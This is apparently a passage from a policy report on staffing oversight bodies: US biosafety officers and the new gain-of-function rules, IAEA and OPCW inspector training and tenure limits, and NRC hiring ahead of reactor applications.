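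Gillum acknowledges that the anecdotes come from one career, but they suggest that biosafety officers need time to learn both the field and their particular institution. An experienced officer who moves to another university already knows the pathogens and regulations but has to learn the new buildings and people. A university that loses its only officer therefore loses local knowledge that even a well-qualified replacement will need time to acquire.

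Several organizations have tried to make the training more formal. The National Biosafety and Biocontainment Training Program, based at NIH, offered fellows about two years of supervised work alongside practising safety staff. ABSA International registers biosafety professionals based on their education and experience, and gives a higher certificate to those who also pass an exam. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA) examines candidates worldwide in separate subjects, such as biorisk management. Totals for fellows and certificate holders are hard to find, so it is unclear what share of the few thousand US officers have any of these qualifications.

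*Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* describes shorter courses, lasting several days or a week, for staff who work with select agents. The courses cover risk assessment, federal rules and the equipment of high-containment laboratories. People who complete them can then train colleagues, but each institution still has to add instruction on its own building and research.

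Officers have argued for years about whether a certificate or experience is better evidence of competence. A scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, replying to Gillum in Issues in Science and Technology's *Training More Biosafety Officers*, made a good case for writing lessons down and teaching them. Some lessons come only from accidents, but one accident should be enough to teach the whole profession. However, the scholar noted that a shared file of security weaknesses could reach an insider who wants to exploit them, so officers may have to pass on security lessons through people they trust.

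### A survey of 541 professionals

The best recent numbers on these teams come from *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,096 people found through ABSA International and NIH's list of committee contacts. Between 8 March and 10 April 2024, 541 people (49%) answered all or part of it. The researchers excluded 21 who worked outside the United States, which left 520.

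The survey covered two sets of rules then in force. A 2014 policy on "dual use research of concern" applied to 15 listed pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. A 2017 framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent and that could probably spread uncontrollably and cause severe disease. Of the 407 people who answered the question on dual-use research, 126 said their workplace did research under the 2014 policy, and 50 did not know.

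Many teams were small. Of the 392 people who gave a number, 87 worked at an institution with one biosafety or biosecurity practitioner or none, and 137 at an institution with five or more. Answers differed sharply with team size:

| Practitioners at the institution | Does research under the 2014 dual-use policy | Does research that may create enhanced pandemic pathogens | Reviews dual-use risks beyond what the policy requires | Average rating of its system for reporting violations (out of 5) |
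|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 17% | 17% | 45% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 21% | 14% | 49% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 43% | 24% | 66% | 3.8 |
| 5 or more | 56% | 32% | 56% | 4.0 |

The percentages leave out respondents who did not know. The ratings are respondents' opinions of their own institution's arrangements, such as hotlines and online forms, so they don't show whether larger teams caught more violations.

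Respondents also rated financial support for this work poorly. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), those at academic institutions gave it 2.9 for select agent oversight, 2.1 for dual-use oversight and 1.8 for enhanced pathogens. Institutions seem to have spent first on what the law required, since select agent rules have the force of law, while the dual-use and enhanced pathogen policies were conditions of federal funding.

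The survey gives some support to fears about retirement. Gillum's essay cited estimates that 54% of biosafety professionals were over 50, and that six times as many were over 70 as under 30. Of the 247 people who gave their age in the 2024 survey, 121 were 51 or older, ten were over 70, and three were 30 or younger. These respondents also skew old, though less than the earlier estimates, but more than half of those surveyed skipped the question.

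### Why larger teams go with riskier research

The size of a biosafety team is strongly linked to dual-use research, but the link does not show which causes the other. A university that plans to work with dangerous pathogens may hire more officers to prepare. One that already has a good team may find it easier to take on such work. It is also possible that neither affects the other, since a large research university is likely to have more scientists of every kind and more safety staff.

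The pattern could also reflect differences in what teams notice. The survey asked people whether their institution did dual-use research, but nobody checked their answers. A single officer overseeing hundreds of laboratories may miss a project that a team of five would recognise. Only 20% of respondents from one-person offices said their institution looked for dual-use risks beyond the policy's lists, so some of those who reported no such research may not have found it. If so, some of the institutions reporting the least risk would be among those that most need help.

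One result suggests that recognition is a problem. Sixty-four respondents, from at least 49 institutions, said their workplace did research that could create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Yet only three institutions had submitted such research to the Department of Health and Human Services for review. Gillum and colleagues suggest that respondents, who are responsible for applying the rule, may have read its definition more broadly than the department did, that most of the work may have had no federal funding, or that the department may have missed it. They could not tell which explanation was right.

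The survey collected answers at only one point in time and allowed several people from the same institution to respond, so some institutions count more than once. Finding out what drives the link between officers and projects would require following the same institutions for several years and recording which came first. Independent reviewers would also have to classify the projects by a single definition.

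The survey paper nevertheless calls four the optimal team size. Teams of four did report the most reviews beyond the policy, but the gap between them and larger teams could be due to chance. The paper also gives the count for these teams as 10 out of 50, which is 20%, but reports it as 66%. This evidence is too weak for institutions to set their staffing at four.

### New rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026

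In May 2024, a few weeks after the survey closed, the Biden administration issued a single policy to replace the 2014 and 2017 rules. It extended dual-use review from the 15 listed agents to all select agents and many other dangerous pathogens. Institutions had until 6 May 2025 to prepare.

That October, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists spent two days at the University of Nevada, Reno, working out how they would apply it. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that participants supported the policy's aims but found its key terms unclear and its new duties unfunded. Some said they did not know how to apply it or explain it to their scientists. They also expected institutions to interpret the same rule differently. The organisers invited the participants, so the workshop cannot show how common these worries were, but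 the disagreement over enhanced pathogens in the survey suggests that they were realistic.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months. NIH issued notices on carrying out the order in May and June 2025 and lists them in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

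The US Government's policy of 20 July 2026 formally replaced the 2024 policy and its predecessors. The executive order remains in force. The suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new review process. The guidance is due by 16 January 2027, so potentially dangerous projects may stay suspended into 2027 even if every agency meets that deadline.

Every institution that receives federal life sciences funding must meet the new policy's requirements by that January date. It must set up an "institutional review entity", a committee of at least five people with enough expertise to judge potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and no conflict of interest in the projects they review. It must also name an official to certify funding applications, train its researchers every year and check all its life sciences research against the new definitions, including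 work that the government does not fund.

When an agency is considering funding a potentially dangerous project, the scientist and the committee must write a full assessment of its risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks. If the project goes ahead, the committee must review the plan at least once a year. If work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

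An institution that breaks the rules may lose its current funding and up to five years of future federal life sciences money. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) adds that a false certification may expose the institution to claims under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

The policy text is inconsistent about which institutions need a committee. One passage requires a committee only at institutions whose federally funded research has the potential to be dangerous gain-of-function work, while the timetable requires one at every institution that receives federal life sciences funding. The difference determines whether a college with one biosafety officer and no dangerous pathogens must find five qualified reviewers. Agencies have until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, which could resolve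 the inconsistency.

NIH wants to replace the guidelines that govern the biosafety committees. Its draft, in *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover unmodified pathogens as well as modified ones, closing the gap Gillum described. It would set the level of review by risk and cut paperwork for low-risk research. Comments are open until 19 October 2026, and the final policy would take effect six months after publication.

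The draft's net effect on workload is hard to predict, because it covers more pathogens but exempts safe experiments. The reviews will probably get harder, because the July policy replaces lists of agents with expert judgement. The policy provides no money to institutions for this work.

### Degrees, better jobs and research on accidents

IFBA's *Addressing the Global Shortage of Biosafety & Biosecurity Professionals through Education* (2022) attributes the shortage partly to the profession's obscurity. Science students rarely hear of it, and those who do find no obvious way to enter it. In response, IFBA developed a four-year bachelor's degree with Masinde Muliro University of Science and Technology in Kenya. Students take microbiology and related courses for two years, then specialise in biosafety and biosecurity and gain practical experience.

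In August 2022 the course still needed approval from the university and the national regulator, so the first students could not have graduated before the second half of 2026. It is too early to know whether graduates stay in the field or how much supervision they need in their first job. A degree can teach microbiology and risk assessment, and a placement can give some practice, but graduates still have to learn the layout of their employer's building after they are hired.

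New graduates also need jobs they will want to keep. The Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), whose members include US state and local laboratories, published a model job description in *Competency-based Biosafety Professional Position Description Template* (2025). In it, APHL asks employers for a permanent post, a salary that matches the job's breadth, and paid time for courses and contact with officers elsewhere. Federal inspectors said in 2017 that they lacked this last item. The duties include assessing biological risks, training staff, planning for emergencies, and fitting respirators. An employer could adopt the whole template without waiting for a new degree.

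Biosafety officers also often lack evidence for the advice they give, and funding biosafety research would help. Casagrande (2019), in *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed*, proposed $10 million a year for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, slightly less than 0.2% of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute. Researchers could watch people work in a mock laboratory to measure how often they spill liquids or contaminate their hands when removing gloves. They could also establish the minimum conditions for killing a pathogen and the tests needed to confirm that it is dead, which matters because the Department of Defense has shipped live anthrax that it believed was dead.

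Casagrande's estimate of the benefits is less convincing, though the case for collecting the data does not depend on it. He suggests that 20% of laboratory workers may cause 80% of the harm from accidents, and that retraining or removing them would immediately cut the risk of a serious accident by 80%. Nobody had shown that the 80/20 split holds in biology laboratories. Even if it did, some of those workers might have been unlucky or have done the most dangerous jobs, and their replacements would do the same jobs.

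*Biosafety Needs to Redefine Itself as a Science* argues that people see biosafety as enforcing rules, which puts off both funders and recruits, although officers already run experiments to find out, for example, how to decontaminate waste with limited equipment. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a staff shortage consists mainly of job advertisements and the authors' experience. Research funding might draw more scientists into the field, though some might prefer studying accidents to reviewing registration forms.

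### Reviewing one's own employer

Even with these remedies, the institution that earns grants from research still pays the officer who may have to stop an experiment. Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a similar conflict. As a student, Gillum learned that the person with formal authority to close a laboratory could not always do so in practice, and that tenured professors got more leniency than other staff. Officers used the committee to make an unwelcome decision look less like one person's opinion. Some of his colleagues would not discuss problems even with other officers, because they feared looking incompetent or losing their jobs after bad publicity.

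Gillum, Knight and Vogel cite a 2023 study by Basbug and colleagues, which found that senior scientists with high standing in their institution often resist safety requirements. Better training would not give a junior officer more power over such a scientist.

Yet a wholly external reviewer would lack much of what makes a local one useful. Gillum knew which valve to close because he worked there every day, and a visitor would have had to ask. The sensible division is for local staff to look for hazards and for outsiders to decide on the most dangerous projects and check a sample of the rest. The July 2026 policy partly does this by requiring potentially dangerous projects to go to a national review body before they can receive federal money. But the scientist and the institution still make the first judgement about which projects are potentially dangerous.

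*Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* proposes going further, with a single agency that would bring together rules now spread across CDC, NIH, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency. It would monitor compliance and run a confidential hotline for reporting violations, which an officer could use when a powerful colleague refuses to listen. It would also oversee privately funded dual-use research if Congress passed a law; otherwise, it could only invite private laboratories to take part. The July 2026 policy has the same limit, and according to a footnote in it, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation.

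A national agency could make the rules more consistent and give local officers some protection from their employers. Institutions would still need these officers, because the proposal leaves regular monitoring of dual-use projects to the institutional committees. The agency would also need its own experts. The country has only a few thousand biosafety professionals, many of them near retirement, so the agency would probably have to recruit from the institutions it would oversee.

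## Nuclear and chemical treaty inspectors

International inspectorates have long recruited many of their experts from the governments and industries they oversee. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants. Each organisation's member states also control its budget and staff rules. The OPCW's members limited most professional staff to seven years of service and have repeatedly added exceptions since 2014.

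### The IAEA's growing workload

Under a safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material and lets IAEA inspectors check it. They measure the material, audit plant records, and examine seals and camera recordings to see whether anyone has moved anything between visits. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025.

In 2024 IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Massimo Aparo, head of the safeguards department, said in the agency's announcement that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities were still increasing, and that he expected the workload to keep growing as more countries turned to nuclear power. National nuclear regulators face the same prospect, but each can ask a single government for more staff.

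The rounded totals for 2023 were the same as for 2024. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days at the sites in 2023, or roughly five days per activity. These figures are too coarse to show whether the inspectorate is keeping up with the growth in material. Judging that would require the number of qualified inspectors and the safeguards budget over the same years.

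Member states allowed the IAEA's regular budget almost no real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003, when they agreed to spend more on safeguards. An inspectorate with a flat budget has to visit less often or find cheaper ways to check. Cameras that send their data to Vienna, for example, reduce travel, but the agency still needs staff there who can interpret the data.

### Training and borrowed experts

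IAEA recruits usually arrive with a degree in science or engineering and several years' work in the nuclear field. They still have to learn how to measure material inside a sealed container, how to spot signs of diversion in a plant's accounts, and what the safeguards agreement allows an inspector to ask for. They spend several months on courses and exercises, then learn from experienced colleagues on real inspections.

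The IAEA owns no power reactors or enrichment plants, so it cannot give recruits realistic practice on its own premises. Some member states open working plants for exercises. The United States has trained IAEA inspectors for decades at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where they can practise on real uranium and plutonium. Governments also lend the IAEA specialists, known as "cost-free experts", and pay for them. National laboratories develop instruments and analyse samples for the agency.

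Borrowing from member countries lets the IAEA use people and buildings it could not afford to keep, and brings in specialists with current knowledge of their field. But the lending country decides whom to send and can stop at any time. Countries with large nuclear industries have the most to lend, so an agency that serves all its members relies heavily on a few of them. An expert who expects to return to a government job may also find it awkward to reach a conclusion that the government dislikes.

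### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a weapon, and did some of that work in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter.

The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War. UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and gave inspectors much wider access than a safeguards agreement did. Helped by intelligence from governments, the inspectors found equipment for separating uranium isotopes with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then largely abandoned for enriching uranium.

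The failure happened mainly because inspectors lacked access and information about where to look beyond the declared rooms. More inspectors would only have visited those rooms more often. Similarly, more US inspectors would not have found the forgotten smallpox vials.

The IAEA's legal authority to inspect undeclared sites was less clear. It could already request a "special inspection" if a country's declaration seemed inadequate, but it had never used this power to visit an undeclared site. Its member states confirmed in 1992 that it could do so. The IAEA tried in North Korea the following year, but the government refused and the agency could not force its way in. North Korea also announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement under which most countries accept safeguards.

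The IAEA had found grounds for that request by comparing North Korea's account of its plutonium with samples from its laboratories. This took skills that counting declared material did not require. In 1997 member states approved a model for an "additional protocol", under which a country gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. The extra information and access increased the agency's need for people who could interpret trace particles, satellite images and public literature, so retraining existing staff became as important as hiring new inspectors.

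Some legal limits remain, and hiring more inspectors would not remove them either. Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most inspections. The IAEA's governing board approved a stricter version in 2005, but some countries have kept the old one, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion about them.

### The OPCW's seven-year limit

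In July 1999, two years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the OPCW's member states limited professional staff to seven years' service, apart from some exempt categories. The OPCW (2003) later set average turnover at one-seventh of the affected staff a year. The Director-General could temporarily keep some people longer, but by the end of 2009 nobody covered by the limit was to stay beyond seven years.

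The OPCW's *Vacancy Notice* (2017), which sought analytical chemists and specialists in chemical production, offered a two-year contract with six months' probation. An inspector would therefore need extensions to stay the full seven years.

In their decisions, the member states describe the OPCW as a "non-career organisation" but hardly argue for the idea, though they repeatedly mention recruiting from as many countries as possible. Under the Convention, competence comes first, but geographical spread also counts, and a post opens to other nationalities only when its holder leaves. Turnover also lets the OPCW hire chemists who recently worked in industry and know how modern plants operate, and it keeps a permanent group of officials from controlling how the organisation works.

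Limiting inspectors' tenure reduces the number who are qualified at any time, and the reduction is larger when recruits take longer to qualify. Consider a hypothetical inspectorate with 140 posts, where everyone serves a full term, departures are evenly spread and recruits take an assumed two years to qualify. With a seven-year limit, 20 people leave each year, 40 are in training and 100 are qualified. With 20-year careers, seven leave each year, 14 are in training and 126 are qualified.

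In practice, departures are also uneven. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) records that 35 inspectors reached the end of their terms in 2023, including 21 team leaders. Most had presumably joined in about 2016, so the organisation could foresee their departure years in advance.

The OPCW could not foresee the COVID-19 pandemic, which prevented many of the inspections on which the successors to its departing inspectors would have gained experience. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) projected a shortage of experienced inspectors for 2023 and 2024 because too few junior inspectors would be ready for promotion. Classroom training could not make up for the missing fieldwork, so even an inspectorate that hires on time can run short of experienced staff if its recruits do too few inspections.

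### Syria in 2013

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, during its civil war. The OPCW's members and the UN Security Council wanted Syria's chemical weapons programme eliminated by mid-2014. The OPCW had never sent staff into a war zone for an operation this large, and it had only days to prepare. Its first team, of 19 people, arrived on 1 October, and by 1 November Syria's declared production equipment was unusable.

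The best account of the staffing is *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015), a review by an outside consultant for the OPCW's Director-General. Everyone who went to Syria volunteered. Managers picked people for their skills, whatever their department, and the United Nations, Germany and the United States helped train them for hostile environments. A planning group of 30 experts worked out how to take the chemicals abroad, and member states supplied ships, escorts and destruction plants.

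The OPCW had to delay or cancel routine work when it moved inspectors to Syria. It hired additional inspectors on short service contracts to cover the gaps and brought back some former verification specialists. It also hired a consultant who knew large commercial contracts, because its tender for destroying chemicals was worth twice what the organisation normally bought in a year. Rehiring was not always easy, because few people outside the OPCW had the right background and those who did were not always available.

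Trapp concluded that some assumptions behind the seven-year limit were unrealistic. Technically excellent recruits still needed considerable time to learn the legal and political side of disarmament. In Syria, inspectors had to negotiate with officials and write reports that ambassadors could understand, and many learned to do this during the mission. Trapp therefore recommended keeping enough experienced staff in key jobs, staying in touch with a pool of outside experts, and preparing contracts so that they could be hired quickly.

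The evidence is limited. The 54 people who contributed to the survey answers and the 33 who were interviewed were all current or former staff, and some had a personal interest in longer contracts. The review also didn't compare how well newer and more experienced inspectors performed. Still, the organisation had difficulty finding replacements, which supports the case for keeping more experience in-house.

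Trapp's account also contains evidence against simply keeping staff longer. He found that 16 years of routine work had produced an institutional culture unsuited to emergencies, even though the seven-year limit had been in place for most of that time. Contingency plans were largely theoretical. Staff turnover had not changed these habits, probably because newcomers learned the same procedures from the people they replaced.

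### Exceptions to the limit

Member states began letting former inspectors return in December 2014, before Trapp had finished his review. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) called this an exceptional measure, available only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience could be found. Member states have renewed the measure four times and have also relaxed the limit for other staff.

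| Year | Who may stay or return | For how long | Maximum number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Former inspectors, after at least a year away | Up to three years | 20% of serving inspectors |
| 2023 | Serving staff with an excellent record, where a task needs continuity | Up to three more years, one year at a time | 10 posts |
| 2024 | Former inspectors, after a break of unspecified length | Up to three years | 20% of authorised inspector posts |
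| 2025 | Former staff, normally after at least three years away | Another seven-year term, once only | 20 posts |

The change in how the 20% is calculated lets the organisation rehire more inspectors when posts are vacant. If an inspectorate has 100 authorised posts but only 80 inspectors, the old rule allows 16 rehired inspectors and the new one allows 20.

When it introduced the extensions, the OPCW (2023) acknowledged that its tenure policy might limit its ability to do its job. Its member states noted that comparable organisations applied such limits more flexibly while remaining non-career bodies. The IAEA, for example, also normally limits professional staff to seven years but can keep some longer.

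The OPCW's decision (2025) goes furthest because it allows a total of 14 years of service. Former staff must compete with other candidates for posts selected by the Director-General, who can waive the three-year break if operations require it. Members are due to review the rehiring of inspectors in 2026 and the new seven-year terms in 2027.

Returning inspectors are supposed to pass on what they know through mentoring, joint training and technical databases. Without this, a three-year contract only postpones the loss of their expertise. But the organisation has used the same "exceptional" measure since 2014, which suggests that it has not yet produced enough experienced successors.

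### The Centre for Chemistry and Technology

The OPCW's main new training facility is its Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which was in its third year in November 2025. The Centre houses the organisation's laboratory and a hub where staff can train and test equipment. In 2025 the hub introduced an AI-supported tool that searches publications, patents and news for technology that inspectors might use.

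The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that the organisation ran 30 courses for staff who inspect industry in the five months to March 2026, 13 of them at the Centre. Fifty-three inspectors attended at least one, and inspectors spent a total of 984 days in training, an average of about 19 days each. US select-agent inspectors, by comparison, struggled in 2017 to leave their casework for training at all.

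These are substantial amounts of training, though the figures don't measure what inspectors could do afterwards. Laboratory training can teach them to use a new instrument, but it is less suited to teaching them how to deal with an evasive plant manager or decide when an odd document warrants another visit.

Real inspections provide that experience. The OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. The organisation also had to take €3 million from its reserve because member states paid late in 2025.

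The Centre also trains people from member states. According to the OPCW (2025), 120 Ukrainian experts had attended courses there on taking samples for investigations of chemical weapons use. Such courses strengthen national services first, but they may also widen the pool from which the OPCW later recruits.

Trapp had recommended a permanent unit to plan for emergency operations like the one in Syria. By July 2025, the OPCW had assigned inspectorate staff to plan exercises and lead non-routine missions, including investigations of alleged chemical weapons use (OPCW, 2025). The hardest test of this preparation is still under way in Syria.

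### Syria after 2024

The fall of the Assad government in December 2024 gave the OPCW much better access to Syria and much more work. Inspectors had dealt with the weapons that Syria declared in 2013, but the declaration was incomplete. By March 2026, the OPCW had resolved seven of the 26 questions it had raised about the declaration since 2014. More than 100 locations may have been connected to the chemical weapons programme, and OPCW experts had visited 20 of them in the previous year. In January 2026, the new authorities also handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages.

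An inspector who joined in 2014 and served a normal term would have left by 2021, so probably few of the people now reading those papers worked on the original declaration, unless the OPCW kept or rehired earlier inspectors. Replacements are hard to hire from outside because few countries have destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons. The OPCW expects to rely on Germany and other states that have this expertise. Its Investigation and Identification Team, which identifies who carried out attacks in Syria, has also been passing its skills to other units.

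Even experienced inspectors can fail if they cannot reach a site in time. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The organisation and the Syrian authorities postponed a visit because they could not guarantee the team's safety. When inspectors arrived in late January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard, and they promised to investigate.

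### Rotation or long careers

People who favour rotation argue that specialists' knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave the laboratory or factory. The same argument supports short government "tours of duty" for AI specialists. If outside knowledge is out of date after five years, the imaginary inspectorate of 140 posts would have 40 employees who had been away from their old field for too long under a seven-year limit, and 105 with 20-year careers. Long careers produce more qualified inspectors but also more people who need retraining.

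Rotation may also keep inspectors from staying long enough to become too friendly with the organisations they inspect. But an inspector who must leave after seven years has to think about the next job, which may be with one of those organisations or a government that sends them business. It is hard to know whether long service or the need for another job harms independence more, and neither the IAEA's experience in Iraq nor the OPCW's in Syria settles the question.

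Those who favour long careers argue that experience brings judgement and preserves the memory of old cases. Syria supports their argument, because the work there has lasted longer than a normal OPCW staff term and the 2013 mission struggled to hire people who already understood disarmament. Knowledge of old technology can also matter. An expert who knew only the latest enrichment methods might have overlooked Iraq's electromagnets.

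Iraq offers little evidence that long careers are enough on their own. However long inspectors had served, they could not judge buildings they never entered, and years of checking declared material may have made that approach seem sufficient. Syria counts against relying on either long careers or regular turnover alone. The OPCW had regular turnover and still developed rigid routines, and some of the skills that helped it came from outside, including previous experience in dangerous places and knowledge of commercial contracts.

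Whether an inspectorate should rotate or retain staff depends on where people can keep learning. A chemical company or nuclear laboratory is a good place to learn current industrial methods, so an inspectorate can rotate the staff who provide that knowledge. Experience of verifying disarmament builds up mostly inside the inspectorates and a few national programmes, so the people who have it should be able to stay, and should work alongside newcomers before they leave.

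The OPCW's 2025 rule could combine inspection experience with up-to-date knowledge, since a former inspector may return for seven years after working in industry. But the rule covers at most 20 posts, and the new term ends as abruptly as the first. Member states reviewing the rule in 2027 would benefit from knowing how soon returning inspectors can lead a team compared with new recruits, and whether the colleagues they mentored can take over when they leave.

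## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hiring ahead of demand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. In the mid-2000s it expected a wave of applications to build new ones, and it hired hundreds of people before the first application arrived. Power companies eventually finished only two of the reactors. The NRC now expects another wave, but it has about 1,500 fewer employees than it had in 2010. An overseer that hires early, as the NRC did in the 2000s, relies on a forecast that may be wrong. If it waits for the work to arrive, it will be short of qualified people, which is the risk the NRC is taking now.

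### Preparing for 31 reactors

For nearly three decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, no company applied to build a new reactor. Interest revived after the Energy Policy Act of 2005 offered financial incentives. By September 2007, companies had told the NRC to expect 20 applications for 31 reactors within about 18 months, according to GAO's *Nuclear Energy* (2007). The NRC also had to keep overseeing the 104 reactors already operating.

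The NRC estimated that each of the first few applications would take about 100,000 hours of staff review, or roughly 60 person-years. The review would last 30 months, and a public hearing would then take about a year. More than half of the review work would fall in the first year, so the NRC could not wait for an application and then build up its staff gradually.

The NRC also tried to reduce the work. The companies planned to use only five reactor designs, so the NRC would review each design once and let later applicants refer to that review. It expected the second application for a design to take about half as much staff time as the first. But this reduction depended on finishing the design reviews first, and several companies planned to apply before the NRC had approved their designs.

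Retirements added to the need for recruits. GAO's *Human Capital* (2007) reports that 16% of NRC employees were already eligible to retire, and that the NRC expected this share to reach 33% by 2010. The agency also wanted to grow from about 3,100 employees at the start of fiscal year 2006 to nearly 4,000 by 2010. To replace retirees and expand, it had to hire 300 to 400 people a year.

### Recruits from industry and universities

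The NRC hired 371 people in fiscal year 2006, beating a target it had already raised from 300 to 350. About half replaced people who had left. More than half were mid-career recruits, many with experience in the nuclear industry, who needed less training than graduates.

Recruitment bonuses helped the NRC attract staff. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2006, the number of bonuses rose from six to more than 140, and their total value rose from $77,000 to $979,000. At least 90% of the mid-career recruits who received one came from the private sector, including many from power plants and reactor manufacturers. These recruits already knew the technology, but some might have to judge the work of former employers.

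Government Executive's *Power Play* (2007) pointed out that the companies wanted to hire the same people. US universities awarded fewer than 700 degrees a year in nuclear engineering and health physics (the study of radiation protection), and the NRC generally hired only US citizens. The agency planned to spend nearly $5 million on university programmes in fiscal year 2007. The money could eventually enlarge the pool, but not in time to produce experienced reviewers for applications due that autumn.

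NRC managers told GAO that new employees typically needed one to several years of technical training and practice to do their jobs fully. Like new IAEA inspectors, these employees took formal courses and learned from experienced colleagues. The NRC could hire a replacement up to a year before an expert left, so that the two could work together. It did this for 12 posts in fiscal year 2006, at a cost of about $565,000. It also brought back 46 retirees on full pay, for about $2.3 million.

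To find out what skills it lacked, the NRC asked employees to record their expertise in a database, and managers compared the results with the work they expected. In fiscal year 2006 it closed about 55 gaps in critical skills but found 115 new ones.

The NRC's headquarters ran out of room, and the search for more space delayed training classes by six months. Other courses started late because manufacturers were still working out the details of the reactor designs that the NRC needed to teach.

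By August 2007 the NRC had 3,536 employees. About 350 of them worked in a new office for new reactors, which the agency planned to expand to about 500 people. It also planned to give about a third of the review work to contractors, including national laboratories, at a cost of about $60 million in fiscal year 2008.

### Who pays for staff hired early

The law required the NRC to recover about 90% of its budget from the companies it regulated. It charges applicants by the hour to review a reactor and covers much of the rest with annual fees on licence holders. These fees spare taxpayers most of the cost and let the NRC's income rise with the number of applications.

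Hourly fees are a poor way to fund hiring ahead of demand, however, because an applicant starts paying when the review begins, while the reviewer has to start training a year or more earlier. Either the owners of existing reactors, who may get nothing in return, or taxpayers have to fund that period. In its request for fiscal year 2026, the NRC planned to recover $819 million (84%) of its $971 million budget from fees. It asked taxpayers for $15 million more than the year before, mainly to prepare for advanced reactors and for international and security work.

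Although the NRC charged fees, Congress still decided how much it could spend. A stopgap law held the NRC's funding for fiscal year 2007 at the previous year's level. The agency warned that it might have to stop most hiring, months before the first applications were due. The budget constrained hiring until Congress passed a new appropriation in February 2007.

The companies that pay the fees also have a reason to oppose spare capacity. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Shelley Capito, the committee's chairman, welcomed a smaller NRC budget partly because it would lower the industry's costs, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. In a quiet year, a reviewer waiting for the next application looks much like waste, which companies can fairly object to paying for.

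### After the wave failed to arrive

The NRC reached about 4,000 employees by 2010, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that defends the agency's recent direction. By then the planned reactors were already in trouble, because cheap natural gas and weak growth in electricity demand made them hard to justify. Companies finished only two of them, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. The NRC took nearly four years to license the pair, compared with its original estimate of three and a half years.

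The agency then shrank to 2,957 employees by July 2024, about a quarter below its peak, at an average rate of only about 2% a year. If attrition had stayed at the 5% or 6% of the mid-2000s, the NRC could have shrunk at this pace without dismissing anyone and still replaced more than half of the people who left. Some old reactors also closed during those years, so not all of the decline was a correction of the earlier hiring.

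The NRC had a large workforce in 2010 but still faced shortages later. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) found that the agency was having difficulty hiring and keeping the staff to license advanced reactors, whose designs differ from those of most existing plants. The NRC had offered bonuses for hard-to-fill posts but had not evaluated whether they worked. GAO had made much the same criticism in 2007.

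### New powers and fewer people

The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, pay more flexibly, and award bonuses for hiring and performance. The agency had long wanted direct hiring authority. The government's personnel office had refused to grant it in 2006, and managers had listed it among the legal powers they most wanted.

Yet two years after the Act passed, the NRC had used neither direct hiring nor the new pay flexibility, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published on 28 September 2026. The agency had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. Officials said they first needed to finish a reorganisation and a planning tool to identify the skills the agency lacked. They had delayed the tool several times and now expected it by the end of 2026.

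In an executive order of 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to reorganise and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The administration wanted to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity. Many people feared that the order would bring deep staff cuts, but in November 2025 the administration argued that the agency would have to grow, as the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* (2025) reports.

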